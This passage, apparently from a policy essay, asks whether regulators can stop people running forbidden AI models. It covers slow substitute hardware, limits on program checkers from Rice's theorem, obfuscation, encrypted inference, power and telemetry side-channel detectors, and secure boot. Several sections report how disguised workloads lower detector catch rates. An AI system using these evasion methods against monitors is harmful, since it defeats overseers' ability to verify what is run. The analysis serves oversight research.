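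The comparison favors the FPGA for two reasons. The A100 graphics processor dates from 2020 and the MI210 from 2022, and Nvidia has since released several faster generations. Small models also leave much of a graphics processor's bandwidth unused, which is why the V80 leads the 4-bit A100 on small models but falls behind it at 32 billion weights. But a person who wants to run a forbidden model doesn't need to beat the newest chip. The V80's tables and indices take up about 1.25 bytes per weight, or 2.1 GB in total, and the design reads them at 250 GB a second. That allows up to about 120 tokens a second, far faster than anyone can read.

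A rule that rated chips by peak arithmetic speed would put the V80 at one twenty-fifth of an A100, yet the two generate text from this model at about the same speed. The low rating is fair for training, because the V80 can perform at most 5.3 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At that rate, one card would need about 600,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. FPGAs therefore weaken a rule against running models much more than a rule against training them.

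Gupta and colleagues report an even larger advantage, over a newer chip. Some recent models, such as Qwen3-Next, replace most of the growing KV cache with a fixed-size summary. One layer's summary takes up 2 MB and fits in an FPGA's internal memory. Gupta and colleagues report that the layer's central calculation takes 63 microseconds per token on the U55C and 285 on Nvidia's H100, which would make the FPGA 4.5 times faster. However, the 63 microseconds come from a design tool's cycle counts, and the design that failed to route was a smaller version of the same circuit. The H100's time is also suspiciously long, because it had to move only 4.2 MB, which takes about two microseconds at its bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second. The other 283 microseconds were probably mostly software overhead, which better software could reduce.

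If a whole model fits inside the FPGA, external memory stops being a limit, as on Taalas's chip. *Researchers Deliver Dramatic Performance, Efficiency Gains for LLMs with the FPGA-Driven TerEffic* describes a compressed model with 370 million weights that ran this way at 12,700 tokens a second, but that model is less than a twentieth the size of Llama 3.1 8B.

### A fast chip that loses to a laptop

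High speeds on very small models can be misleading. In May 2026, two engineering students at the University of Toronto released TALOS-V2, a complete language model on an FPGA board that costs about $300. It generates about 53,000 tokens a second, three times the rate of Taalas's chip. But the model, Andrej Karpathy's microGPT, has only 4,192 weights and invents first names, with each token a single letter.

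Noqta's *University of Toronto Students Burn MicroGPT Onto FPGA* (2026) describes how the chip keeps the weights in its internal memory and uses one block of 16 multipliers for each part of the model in turn. At 56 million clock ticks a second, the multipliers can do about 900 million multiplications a second. Each token needs about 4,192, so the chip could produce at most roughly 214,000 tokens a second. It reaches a quarter of that because it also has to do other steps, such as computing exponentials and choosing a letter.

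The developer naklitechie, in *microGPT across the abstraction stack*, ran the same model in several ways on a 2024 Apple laptop.

| Where microGPT ran | Tokens a second |
|---|---|
| The laptop's graphics processor | 1,865 |
| One-line-at-a-time Python program | 4,332 |
| TALOS-V2 | 53,000 |
| Chrome web browser | 1,341,206 |
| Compiled C program, one processor core | 3,820,760 |

One core of the laptop was 72 times faster than the FPGA. That program computed part of the model before timing began, but the browser version did everything within the timed portion and was still 25 times faster than the FPGA. The graphics processor was slowest because starting each operation took far longer than the arithmetic. SourcePulse's *gateGPT* describes another FPGA version of microGPT, which runs on the much older Virtex-5 at 50,000 to 69,000 tokens a second.

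A regulator can compare such figures by converting them into operations per second. At two operations per weight, TALOS-V2 performs about 440 million operations a second, 14 times as many as the Pentium II running Windows 98.

### How a drawing chip became an AI chip

A rule written in 2000 to control computers for AI would almost certainly have left out graphics cards, because they were in games machines and could do little except draw images.

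Drawing, however, involves the same arithmetic as a neural network. To shade a point, a graphics card multiplies the surface's colour by each light's brightness and adds the results. In 2001 Scott Larsen and David McAllister, at the University of North Carolina, used this arithmetic to multiply tables of numbers. They stored the tables as images and had the card draw one on top of the other. A point with the values 6 and 4 under lights of 5 and 3 gets a brightness of 6 × 5 + 4 × 3 = 42, which is a dot product. The results were rough because cards of the time stored each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255.

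Game developers wanted more realistic lighting, so within two years chip manufacturers had added support for fractional numbers and let programmers write short programs for each point. In 2004 researchers at Stanford released Brook, a language that let programmers write general calculations without presenting them as drawing. Nvidia released CUDA, its own set of tools for general computing, in 2007. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image-recognition network on two gaming cards and won a major competition by a wide margin. The field soon adopted graphics processors.

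That took 11 years, and the signs were visible in 2001. The cards did many multiplications at once and had fast memory, each generation was easier to program than the last, and millions of gamers were paying for rapid improvement. A regulator could look for the same combination today in the chips that process phone-camera images, mobile radio signals and sensor data in cars. Games consoles have already substituted for scientific computers. In 2010 the US Air Force Research Laboratory built a supercomputer out of more than 1,700 PlayStation 3s.

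### Computers that nobody meant to build

Gwern's catalogue also includes systems that don't resemble computers. On Intel-type processors, the `mov` instruction only copies data from one place to another, but a program made of little else can perform any computation. To test whether two numbers are equal, the program copies a 0 into the memory cell whose address is the first number, then a 1 into the cell whose address is the second, and reads the first cell. If both numbers are 7, the 1 has overwritten the 0, but if they are 7 and 9, cell 7 still holds the 0. The program can then make a decision by using the result as an address from which to fetch one of two stored values.

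Christopher Domas, a security researcher, wrote a compiler that turns ordinary programs into `mov` instructions. Someone used it on the 1993 game Doom, which then took about seven hours to draw each frame. The original drew up to 35 frames a second, so this version is almost a million times slower.

Many other entries rely on a scheme that has only eight rules. Rule 110 works on a row of cells, each of which holds 0 or 1. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

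| Left neighbour, cell, right neighbour | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell's next value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 110. If the row starts with a single 1 at its right-hand end, and cells beyond the edge count as 0, the first five steps look like this:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0 0 1 1
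0 0 0 0 0 1 1 1
0 0 0 0 1 1 0 1
0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1
0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1
```

In the third line, the middle of the three 1s has a 1 on either side, so it becomes 0 in the fourth. On a much longer row, some patterns stay in place and others travel. Matthew Cook showed in 2004 that collisions between travelling patterns can carry out rewriting rules on strings of symbols, much like those Lewandowski and colleagues had a language model follow. Rule 110 can therefore imitate any Turing machine if the starting row encodes a program and its data in the right way.

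So a system is Turing-complete if it can apply these eight rules repeatedly to a row that can keep growing. People have shown this for SVG, a format for web graphics. The image format JPEG XL can also run Rule 110, from a 50-byte file, but it appears to split images into squares at most 1,024 pixels wide, which severely limits what it can compute.

Some systems can apply the rules but can't repeat them unaided. In an early version of Rule 110 written in CSS, the language that sets the colours and layout of web pages, each cell is a tick box. The style rules determine from the boxes above which box comes next and whether it should be ticked. The rules can't tick the box, so a person has to click. The person makes no decisions and only triggers each step, as a processor's clock does. Gwern puts such systems in a separate group for this reason.

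PowerPoint belongs to that group. Tom Wildenhain built a Turing machine out of slide animations and presented it in 2017 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference at Carnegie Mellon University. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Forget About AI Here Comes PowerPoint* (2024), the machine has 1,600 animations and 700 shapes. At each step only one shape responds to a click, and clicking it triggers the animations for the next step. Boing Boing's *Universal punchcard-based Turing machine implemented in Powerpoint animations* (2017) notes that the machine runs any code, but very slowly. A program could do the clicking instead of a person.

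Churchill, Biderman and Herrick (2019) built one of Rogozhin's universal machines, with two states and 18 symbols, in a two-player game of Magic: The Gathering, where people have to move the cards. Each square of the tape is a creature. The creature's type represents the symbol on that square, so an Aetherborn stands for symbol 1 and a Sliver for symbol 18. Its strength shows how far it is from the machine's current position. The creature at that position has strength 2, its neighbours have 3, and so on.

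To read the square, a player casts a spell that lowers every creature's strength by 2, which kills only the weakest. Its death triggers one of 36 cards, one for each combination of state and symbol. For example, one card creates a white Sliver whenever an Aetherborn dies. This writes symbol 18, and the colour white means "move left". Two more spells then strengthen the creatures on the right by 1 and weaken those on the left by 1, so the left-hand neighbour now has strength 2. The players have no choices, because the cards force every move. An earlier version failed because some of its cards used the word "may", which let a player refuse an action. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) adds a newer card game to the list.

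In February 2026 the programmer Lyra Rebane removed the need for clicks in CSS. Style rules normally can't use a value to update itself, so they can't count. *Putting the C in CSS Crimes* describes a workaround that uses three variables and a repeating animation. In successive steps, the page copies A into B, copies B into C, and sets A to C plus one. Because the updates happen at different times, no variable depends directly on itself, and A goes up by one in each cycle.

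With repetition solved, the rest resembles any processor. Other variables act as memory. One of them, the instruction pointer, holds the address of the current instruction and normally advances to the next. A jump instruction changes that address, and a conditional jump changes it only if an earlier comparison had a particular result. These jumps are enough for loops and decisions. The finished page imitates Intel's 8086 processor from 1978 closely enough to run compiled C programs. Rebane writes in *x86CSS* that it has 1.5 kilobytes of memory unless the user asks for more, and that it works only in Chromium-based browsers, such as Chrome.

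It runs at about 5 steps a second, a million times slower than the original 8086. If each weight of microGPT took ten instructions, the page would need more than two hours to produce one letter.

Unusual hosts aren't always this slow. Alex Bolenok wrote a GPT-2-style language model as a single 498-line database query (Willison, 2024, *6th January 2024*), and Sun and colleagues built a SQL version of Llama that is fast enough to use.

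### A chatbot inside Minecraft

CraftGPT is a working but tiny chatbot that a player known as sammyuri built in the game Minecraft from redstone, a material that carries on-off signals between blocks. A commenter on Hacker News explains how redstone makes a NAND gate. Two wires that join act as an OR gate, and a redstone torch reverses a signal. If both inputs pass through torches before they join, the output is off only when both inputs are on. Two gates that feed each other can store a bit, so redstone can provide memory as well as arithmetic.

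The model has 5,087,280 weights in six layers, most of them stored as 8-bit numbers. It has a vocabulary of 1,920 tokens and can process only 64 tokens at a time. Sammyuri trained it outside the game on simple English conversations, then built the finished weights into the structure. The build occupies a space of about 439 million blocks, much of it air, according to GamesRadar+'s *Want a ChatGPT response that takes 2 hours?* When asked how it was, the model replied that it felt "quite happy today". The demonstration video shows the model at its best, and PC Gamer's *The gamers have done it again* quotes sammyuri's warning that it often goes off topic or produces garbage.

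A response takes about two hours on special software that runs the game at about 40,000 times its normal speed. At normal speed it would take 80,000 hours, or just over nine years. The project's page, *CraftGPT*, says it could take more than ten. For a reply of a dozen tokens, that is ten minutes per token on the fast version and about nine months per token in the ordinary game. The laptop from the earlier estimates, with 80 GB a second of memory bandwidth, could in theory produce the same reply in a thousandth of a second.

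The computer that hosts the fast version needs at least 32 GB of memory. That is enough to run a compressed Gemma 4 26B, which has about 5,000 times as many weights as the model in Minecraft. Every accidental computer made of software, including PowerPoint and CSS, runs on a real computer and can never be faster than that computer. Someone who already owns the machine gains nothing by using Minecraft to compute, unless a restriction on the machine blocks ordinary programs but allows Minecraft.

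### Substitutes in order of speed

The systems in this section ran models of very different sizes, so they have to be ranked by operations per second instead of tokens per second. The last column of the following table gives the time each system would take to produce a 500-token answer with a model of 8 billion weights, which requires 8 trillion operations. It assumes that each system could store the model and run at its usual speed. The baseline is Nvidia's RTX 5090 gaming card.

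| Substitute | Operations a second | Times slower than the gaming card | Time for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming card | 7 trillion | 1 | 1 second |
| V80 FPGA with LUT-LLM | 400 billion | 17 | 20 seconds |
| 2016 server | 90 billion | 80 | 1.5 minutes |
| Ordinary laptop | 80 billion | 90 | 1.7 minutes |
| TALOS-V2 | 440 million | 16,000 | 5 hours |
| Pentium II | 31 million | 230,000 | 3 days |
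| CraftGPT, 40,000 times normal speed | 17,000 | 400 million | 15 years |
| Commodore 64 | 830 | 8 billion | 300 years |
| CSS processor | 1 | 7 trillion | 250,000 years |
| CraftGPT, normal speed | 0.4 | 17 trillion | 600,000 years |
| PowerPoint | 0.1 | 70 trillion | 2.5 million years |
| Magic: The Gathering | 0.002 | 4,000 trillion | 150 million years |

The Commodore 64 figure comes from adunk's *Transformer AI Model Successfully Runs on Commodore 64 with 25,000 Parameters*, which reports about 60 seconds per token on the unmodified 1982 home computer. Its processor has no multiply instruction and works on eight bits at a time, so each weight takes about 2,400 clock ticks. The rows for PowerPoint and Magic assume one machine step a second and one a minute, respectively, and ten steps for each operation. Ten is a low estimate, because the Turing machine in the first section took eight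 steps to add 1 and 1. Judging by Doom, a `mov`-only program would fall between the Pentium II and the fast version of CraftGPT.

The table has a wide gap after the laptop. Every device above the gap can deliver an answer within minutes, so a regulator who wants to keep people from running a model has to deal with all of them. Ordinary processors matter most because they are everywhere. Large FPGAs are scarcer and harder to program, but any rule that lists graphics processors or AI accelerators should cover them too. It should also count memory bandwidth as well as peak arithmetic speed. The rule can leave out small FPGAs like the one in TALOS-V2, because a used laptop is faster and holds a larger model.

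Nothing below the gap matters as hardware today, and combining many slow devices would barely speed up a single answer. But a mass-market chip can move up the table within a few years, as graphics cards did, so the list needs regular review. PowerPoint and CSS will stay at the bottom, because anything that speeds up their host also speeds up ordinary programs. They matter only to a regulator who tries to control what a computer runs by inspecting its programs, since a slide show or a web page might not look like a program.

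## Whether a checker can recognise a forbidden program

A program rule needs a checker, a procedure that inspects a program, or the traces it produces while running, and decides whether the rule forbids it. No checker can correctly judge every program by what it computes, but the proof does not rule out imperfect checkers that are still useful to a regulator.

### The halting problem

The proof starts with a simpler question, whether a given program will ever stop when run on a given input. Running the program gives the answer if it stops, but a program still running after a year might stop the next day or never. The halting problem is to find a general method that always gives the right answer in finite time.

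There is no such method. Suppose someone has written a program H, and H(p, x) always answers correctly whether program p stops on input x. Then it is easy to write a program C that does the opposite of whatever H answers:

```
C(p):
    if H(p, p) answers "stops", loop forever
    if H(p, p) answers "runs forever", stop
```

When C runs on its own text, it loops forever if H outputs "stops" and stops if H outputs "runs forever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. In 1936 Turing proved a closely related result about machines that print digits, and later logicians gave it this form.

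In theory, a checker could get around this limit because a real computer has finite memory. It could run the program until it stops or until the whole memory returns to an earlier state, after which the program must repeat itself forever. But a single kilobyte of memory has about 10^2,466 possible states, so the wait could be far longer than the age of the universe.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in his 1951 doctoral thesis. Rice's theorem is about a program's behaviour, meaning what it computes, such as the square of its input. It doesn't cover properties of the program's text, such as containing the word *loop*, which a checker can test by reading the text. The theorem states that if some programs have a certain behavioural property and others lack it, no method can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

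Take the property "computes a language model". Say that a program has it if, for any text, it returns a score for each possible next token, and the scores meet some fixed standard of quality. Suppose a checker could recognise this property in every program. Four steps would then solve the halting problem:

1. Take a program L that does compute a language model, such as ordinary software with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B.
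2. Take any program P and any input x for which somebody wants to know whether P stops.
3. Write a new program Q. When Q receives a text, it first runs P on x and ignores the result. Then it runs L on the text and returns L's scores.
4. Give Q to the checker, without running it.

If P stops on x, Q reaches its second stage and returns the same scores as L for every text, so Q computes a language model. If P never stops, Q never returns anything, so it doesn't compute a language model. The checker's verdict on Q would therefore show whether P stops on x. No program can determine this for every P and x, so the checker cannot exist.

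The proof assumes only that some program computes a language model and that a program that never answers doesn't, so it works equally well for face recognition or chess. If the silent program does have the property, as with "never prints a swear word", L becomes a program that lacks it, and the checker's yes and no answers swap meanings. Redefining the forbidden behaviour more carefully therefore doesn't help.

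Fred Cohen, an early researcher on computer viruses, published a similar result in 1987. A virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. For any supposedly perfect virus detector, a programmer can write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector calls it harmless, so either answer is wrong. Antivirus software nevertheless stops a great many viruses.

### What the theorem leaves possible

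Rice's theorem rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always finishes and never makes a mistake. A checker becomes possible if the regulator drops one of these requirements.

A checker can run a program for a limited number of steps, for example to find out whether it produces sensible next tokens for 1,000 test prompts within 10 trillion operations each. This would expose an undisguised copy of Llama 3.1 8B, but it would miss a copy that acts as a calculator until someone types a password. The checker can't try every input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^500 different prompts of 100 tokens. Since a model's forward pass always ends, a question about all prompts of a fixed length has a computable answer, but trying every prompt would take far too long.

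A checker can also reject every program that it can't prove acceptable. Linux does this with eBPF, a system for loading small programs into its core. The programs must provably end, and the system also guards against other mistakes that could crash the whole machine. Before a program runs, a verifier follows the possible paths through it and works out which values each variable could have at each point. Suppose the program reads entry *i* of a table whose entries are numbered 0 to 15. If *i* comes straight from a network message, it could be too large, so the verifier rejects the program. If the programmer adds a line that exits when *i* is above 15, the verifier can rule out larger values after that line and allows the read.

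Such a verifier also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose that *a* is between 0 and 15 and the program reads entry *a* + (15 − *a*), which is always entry 15. A verifier that tracks the range of each value separately records only that *a* and 15 − *a* each lie between 0 and 15. It calculates that their sum could be as high as 30, so it rejects the program, and the programmer has to rewrite it. The Linux verifier also rejects a program if it has not finished checking it after examining a million instructions.

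Programmers tolerate this because eBPF programs are short and the verifier protects their own machines. A regulator could similarly accept only programs that provably use too little memory and too few operations to run a large model. That checker would block every large model, but it would also reject video editors, games and weather forecasting software, the kind of collateral damage Felten complained about.

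The simplest conservative checker uses a list of approved programs. It calculates a fingerprint, a short number that depends on every bit of the program's file, and looks it up in the list. The checker doesn't have to analyse the program, but somebody has to review every new version, and the device needs a lock to enforce the list. Approving a web browser or spreadsheet also allows any program it can run. A list of forbidden files is much easier to maintain but much weaker, because changing one bit of a forbidden file gives it a fingerprint that isn't on the list.

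### One model in many forms

A forbidden model can take a very different form and still do the same thing. The neuron with weights 6 and −4 gives 18 for the inputs 5 and 3. Suppose the next neuron multiplies this by a weight of 5, which makes 90. Halving the first two weights to 3 and −2 reduces the first neuron's output to 9, but doubling the next weight to 10 restores the 90. The changes cancel out for all other inputs too, so the two networks do exactly the same thing, although all three weights are different.

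The order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary too. A layer of 4,096 neurons has more than 10^13,000 possible orders, and the network gives the same answers with any of them, apart from rounding. A checker can undo changes that its designers anticipated, for instance by sorting the neurons into a standard order, but the designers can't anticipate every change.

Some versions of a model don't use the same kind of arithmetic as the original. Sun and colleagues turned Llama models into database queries, and one FPGA design replaces most multiplications with stored results. A developer can also train a network of a different design to imitate a model's answers. The imitation has none of the original's weights, and its answers differ slightly. Mathematics can no longer settle whether it counts as the forbidden model, so the rule has to define how similar a copy must be to count.

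Most people who run a forbidden model would probably download the usual file and use the usual software, so a simple checker would catch them. This would last only until someone published a disguised version, because copying it takes no more skill than copying the original.

### Obfuscation and encrypted computation

Programmers can also disguise a program by obfuscating it, which means rewriting it so that it does the same job but nobody can work out how. In 2001 Boaz Barak and six colleagues proved that no method can obfuscate every program perfectly, meaning that the rewritten text reveals nothing a person couldn't learn by giving the program inputs and looking at the outputs.

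Barak and colleagues' counterexample uses two programs that share a secret password and a secret reply. The first returns the reply when given the password and 0 otherwise. The second takes a program as input, runs it on the password, and returns 1 if it gets the secret reply. Someone who can only try inputs on the first program will almost certainly never guess the password, so the program will seem to always return 0. But someone who has its text, however scrambled, can discover otherwise by giving that text to the second program, which will return 1. Barak and colleagues then combined the two into a single program.

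This is of little use to a regulator, because it shows only that obfuscation can't hide everything about some specially designed programs. It doesn't show that a disguised language model would be recognisable. Barak and colleagues also defined a weaker goal, in which nobody can tell apart the obfuscated versions of two equally long programs that compute the same function. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this under well-studied cryptographic assumptions. Known methods are far too slow for a program as large as a language model.

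Homomorphic encryption hides the data instead of the program. A customer sends an encrypted prompt to a server, which computes on it without decrypting it and returns an encrypted answer. A toy version shows that this is possible. To hide the inputs 5 and 3, the customer adds the secret numbers 41 and 17 and sends 46 and 20. The server applies its weights, 6 and −4, and returns 6 × 46 − 4 × 20 = 196. The customer subtracts the secret numbers' contribution, 6 × 41 − 4 × 17 = 178, and gets 18.

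The toy scheme works only for weighted sums, and the customer does as much arithmetic as the server. Fully homomorphic encryption avoids both limits but requires far more computation. Repeated multiplication brings the encrypted numbers closer to the point where the customer can't decrypt them, so the server has to keep refreshing them with a slow operation called bootstrapping.

*Cachemir* (2026) describes a system that takes 1.61 minutes to generate each token with Llama 3 8B under encryption, using GPU acceleration. By the four-step estimate, an RTX 5090 gaming card could generate about 110 tokens a second from the unencrypted model, so encryption makes it roughly 10,000 times slower. A 500-token answer would take more than 13 hours with encryption.

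Encrypting the whole process takes even longer. In most systems the customer has to take part at every token. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) describes a system in which the server chooses each token under encryption, so the customer can go offline until the answer is ready. Running GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, this way on an Nvidia H100 takes 4,630 seconds for the prompt and then 544 seconds per token. The same chip can read the unencrypted weights once in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

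These times are falling quickly. *Cachemir* cites 10.43 minutes for an earlier system to run BERT-Base, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. *TurboFHE* (2026) reports 8.1 seconds for the same model on eight RTX 5090 cards, though part of the difference may come from the hardware.

In the usual arrangement for homomorphic encryption, the server holds the model's weights unencrypted, so a checker on the server could still find a forbidden model, but it couldn't read customers' questions or the model's answers. Homomorphic encryption is therefore a bigger threat to rules about how people use models than to rules about which models they run.

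### Recognising work by its traces

A checker can ignore the program's text and watch the machine instead. Most recent studies of this method test whether it can show if a graphics processor is training a model, running one or doing something else. Telling these uses apart is much easier than recognising a particular model.

Training stands out partly because its power draw dips briefly at the end of each step. The forward and backward passes keep the chip's arithmetic units busy, but the weight update that follows mostly involves moving data. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured this with a probe clamped around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 other jobs. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97 per cent accuracy,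 even for models absent from its training data. All the recordings come from a single chip, so the study doesn't show how well the method transfers to others.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used a classifier to detect training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use, sampled once a second. In 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, it distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the other work as training. When they left one type of chip out of the classifier's examples and tested on that type, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4 per cent. But the readings pass through software that the machine's operator controls, so the operator could fake them unless the chip prevents it.

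More detailed readings can reveal more about the model. *Wave*, a system accepted for a 2026 conference on computer architecture, uses performance counters, which tally a chip's internal operations. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies families of models during inference with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. It also makes a job take 13 to 54 times as long, which few companies would accept for routine monitoring.

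A checker might not need access to individual chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the power draw of the whole building rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and designed a detector that follows the rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. It found at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1 per cent of five-minute periods. A meter that takes two readings a second is enough. The detector still needs testing in a real data centre, and innocent work with a steady rhythm, such as processing documents in bulk, could also set it off.

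Detection from network traffic has a longer record, mainly for cryptocurrency mining. Miners regularly exchange short messages with a server called a mining pool, and the messages' sizes and timing form a pattern even when encryption hides their content. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an F1 score of 0.99 for encrypted mining traffic. An F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of cases that the detector finds, and 1 is perfect.

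High scores in this field deserve some suspicion. *SoK* (Wickramasinghe, Shaghaghi and colleagues, 2025), a review of the research, found that most proposed classifiers for encrypted traffic had mistakenly used unencrypted traffic because their developers relied on old datasets.

### A hundred offenders among a million machines

Even a very accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a million machines are in use and a hundred of them run a forbidden program. A detector that classifies 99 per cent of each group correctly would flag 99 of those hundred machines and 9,999 of the others, so about 99 per cent of its alarms would be false.

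| | Machines | Alarms | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break the rule | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Obey the rule | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,098 | 989,902 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are correct. An alarm still raises the chance that a machine breaks the rule from one in 10,000 to about one in 102, but inspectors who acted on every alarm would visit about 100 innocent owners for each offender. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,000.

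Rahman and Tajdari's false-alarm rate of 3.06 per cent would produce about 30,600 false alarms, or more than 300 for each offender. Continuous monitoring would produce more because it gives every machine many chances to set off an alarm. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor that raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish the rate, but if a million chips each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive about 114,000 an hour.

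A second check can remove most false alarms. *MineShark* (Xi, Fu and colleagues, 2025) monitored a university campus network for ten months, with an average of 3.2 million connections open at once. The system found 105 mining pools before the commercial security products running beside it. When its model flagged a connection, other software looked at who else used the same address and contacted suspicious servers to see whether they behaved like mining pools. This removed over 99.3 per cent of the false alarms and left around 100 suspicious addresses a day. In the example of a million machines, an equally good second check would cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 70.

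Contacting a server takes almost no effort, however, while confirming what an AI chip did might require a visit or a demand for records. The campus test also showed that laboratory results can mislead. One version of the model had a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent on stored data, but on the live network it flagged 2.2 per cent of the traffic it examined, up from 0.2 per cent for the previous version. Some of the increase was useful, since the number of mining addresses found also tripled.

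A regulator can instead set the detector to raise an alarm only when it is almost certain, and accept that it will miss most offenders. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to recognise conversations about money laundering from the size and timing of encrypted messages between users and 28 language models. They estimated that if one conversation in 10,000 were about money laundering, as in the example, every alarm could be correct for 17 of the models if the detector caught only 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations. They had at most 11,716 other conversations per model to test against, too few to establish a false-alarm rate far below one in 10,000. Still, catching 10 per cent of offenders may deter people if the penalty is high.

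Watching fewer and larger targets for longer also helps. Kimpson, Baker and Graham combined their detector's results over a whole day and set the false-alarm rate at about one in 1,000 per facility. A regulator watching 1,000 large data centres would get roughly one false alarm a day. This approach suits a rule against large training runs much better than a rule about what people run on laptops.

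### When the operator tries to hide

All these figures get worse when operators disguise their work. Rahman and Tajdari tested this in five rounds, alternately designing new disguises and retraining the classifier. A classifier trained only on honest work detected between 6 and 96 per cent of the first disguised runs, depending on the disguise, and none of the runs that used the worst disguise of the second round. Once trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every case. It detected 43 to 87 per cent of runs that used the hardest disguises it had not been trained on, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. A regulator therefore has good reason to keep the details of a classifier secret.

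| Study | Without disguise | Hardest disguise | Cost of disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% caught | not given |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught | 28–69% of training speed, across four disguises |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated | at least 96% caught in five minutes | 27% caught in five minutes, 87% in a day | 93% more computing |

Gargiulo and Kulp raised their lowest figure to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that detects the dip in power at the end of a training step. But they wrote the rule for that particular disguise, so the improvement is little evidence that a checker would catch a new one. The extra computing shown in the table may matter as much as the detection rates. An operator who needs almost twice as much computing has to obtain more chips or train for longer, and both increase the risk of discovery. The 93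 per cent figure comes from training a model with only 30 million weights, though, and could be quite different for a large one.

It is harder to check how much computing a chip does from its power draw than to check what type of work it does. The energy used per operation varies with the format of the numbers, their values and the chip's settings, so the same energy use is consistent with very different amounts of arithmetic. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, an inspector with a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of what the chip can do in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. If inspectors can re-run the declared work under the strictest conditions considered, it falls to 5.9 per cent.

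Kimpson's other approach resembles a list of approved programs. The operator declares all the work a chip will do, inspectors record the current it draws during that work, and a monitor later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. This method works without examples of forbidden work. The monitor flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second windows of disguised training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference on the test day, typically after three seconds.

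The monitor's reliability then depends on the inspectors' recordings. When Kimpson left idle time out of them, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the chip's idle time, which made the mistake obvious. But when the recordings already contained some training, the monitor could miss hidden training, with no alarms on declared work to reveal the mistake. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and periodically test the monitor with work it should flag. The experiment used one chip and one small model, and its disguises were not designed to defeat this monitor. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have far more work to declare.

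Neither approach is much use for enforcing a rule that forbids running one particular model. A monitor that separates training from inference can't distinguish a forbidden model from a permitted one of similar size and design, and even *Wave* identifies only families of models.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may become less useful. Models now do more of their computing when they answer questions, and a chip that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning is doing inference as part of training.

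## Whether a device can be locked to approved programs

A device can block forbidden models without recognising them by loading only approved programs. iPhones and games consoles work more or less this way. Universality doesn't prevent this, because Turing's theorem is about what a universal machine does once a program's description is on its tape, and a lock controls who can write on the tape. A locked phone could still run any program that fits in its storage, which was Doctorow's objection to such devices, but its owner can't start an unapproved one.

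Anyone who could replace the checking software could remove the check, so manufacturers fix the first step of startup in hardware and make each step check the next.

### From a fixed key to a signed app

The checks rely on digital signatures. A manufacturer creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a related public key, which it builds into every device. The device can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key.

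Suppose the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and a program's fingerprint is 4. To sign the program, the manufacturer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. The device cubes this signature, which gives 4,096, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4. That matches the fingerprint, so the device loads the program. If someone alters the program and its fingerprint becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, and the device rejects it. (Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is obviously 3 times 11. Real keys of this type use numbers with more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor.)

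A locked phone starts up in four steps:

1. The processor runs a short boot program that the factory wrote into read-only memory. The public key is in the same memory or in fuses, which are tiny links that the factory burns once and nobody can restore.
2. The boot program reads a larger program, the loader, from ordinary storage and checks its signature. If the check fails, the phone stops.
3. The loader checks the operating system in the same way.
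4. The operating system checks each app before it runs. It also keeps most apps from writing new machine code into memory and running it, since nobody would have signed that code.

The signature on an old version of the operating system stays valid even after someone finds a flaw in that version. Many devices therefore record a minimum version number in their fuses and reject anything older.

The same chain protects people from malicious software, and on most PCs the owner can switch it off or add other keys. A regulator can use it to lock a device to approved programs only if the owner can do neither, so the important question about any such system is who holds the private keys.

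### Proving to others what is running

The four steps only control what a device loads. Remote attestation lets the device prove to another computer over a network which programs it has started.

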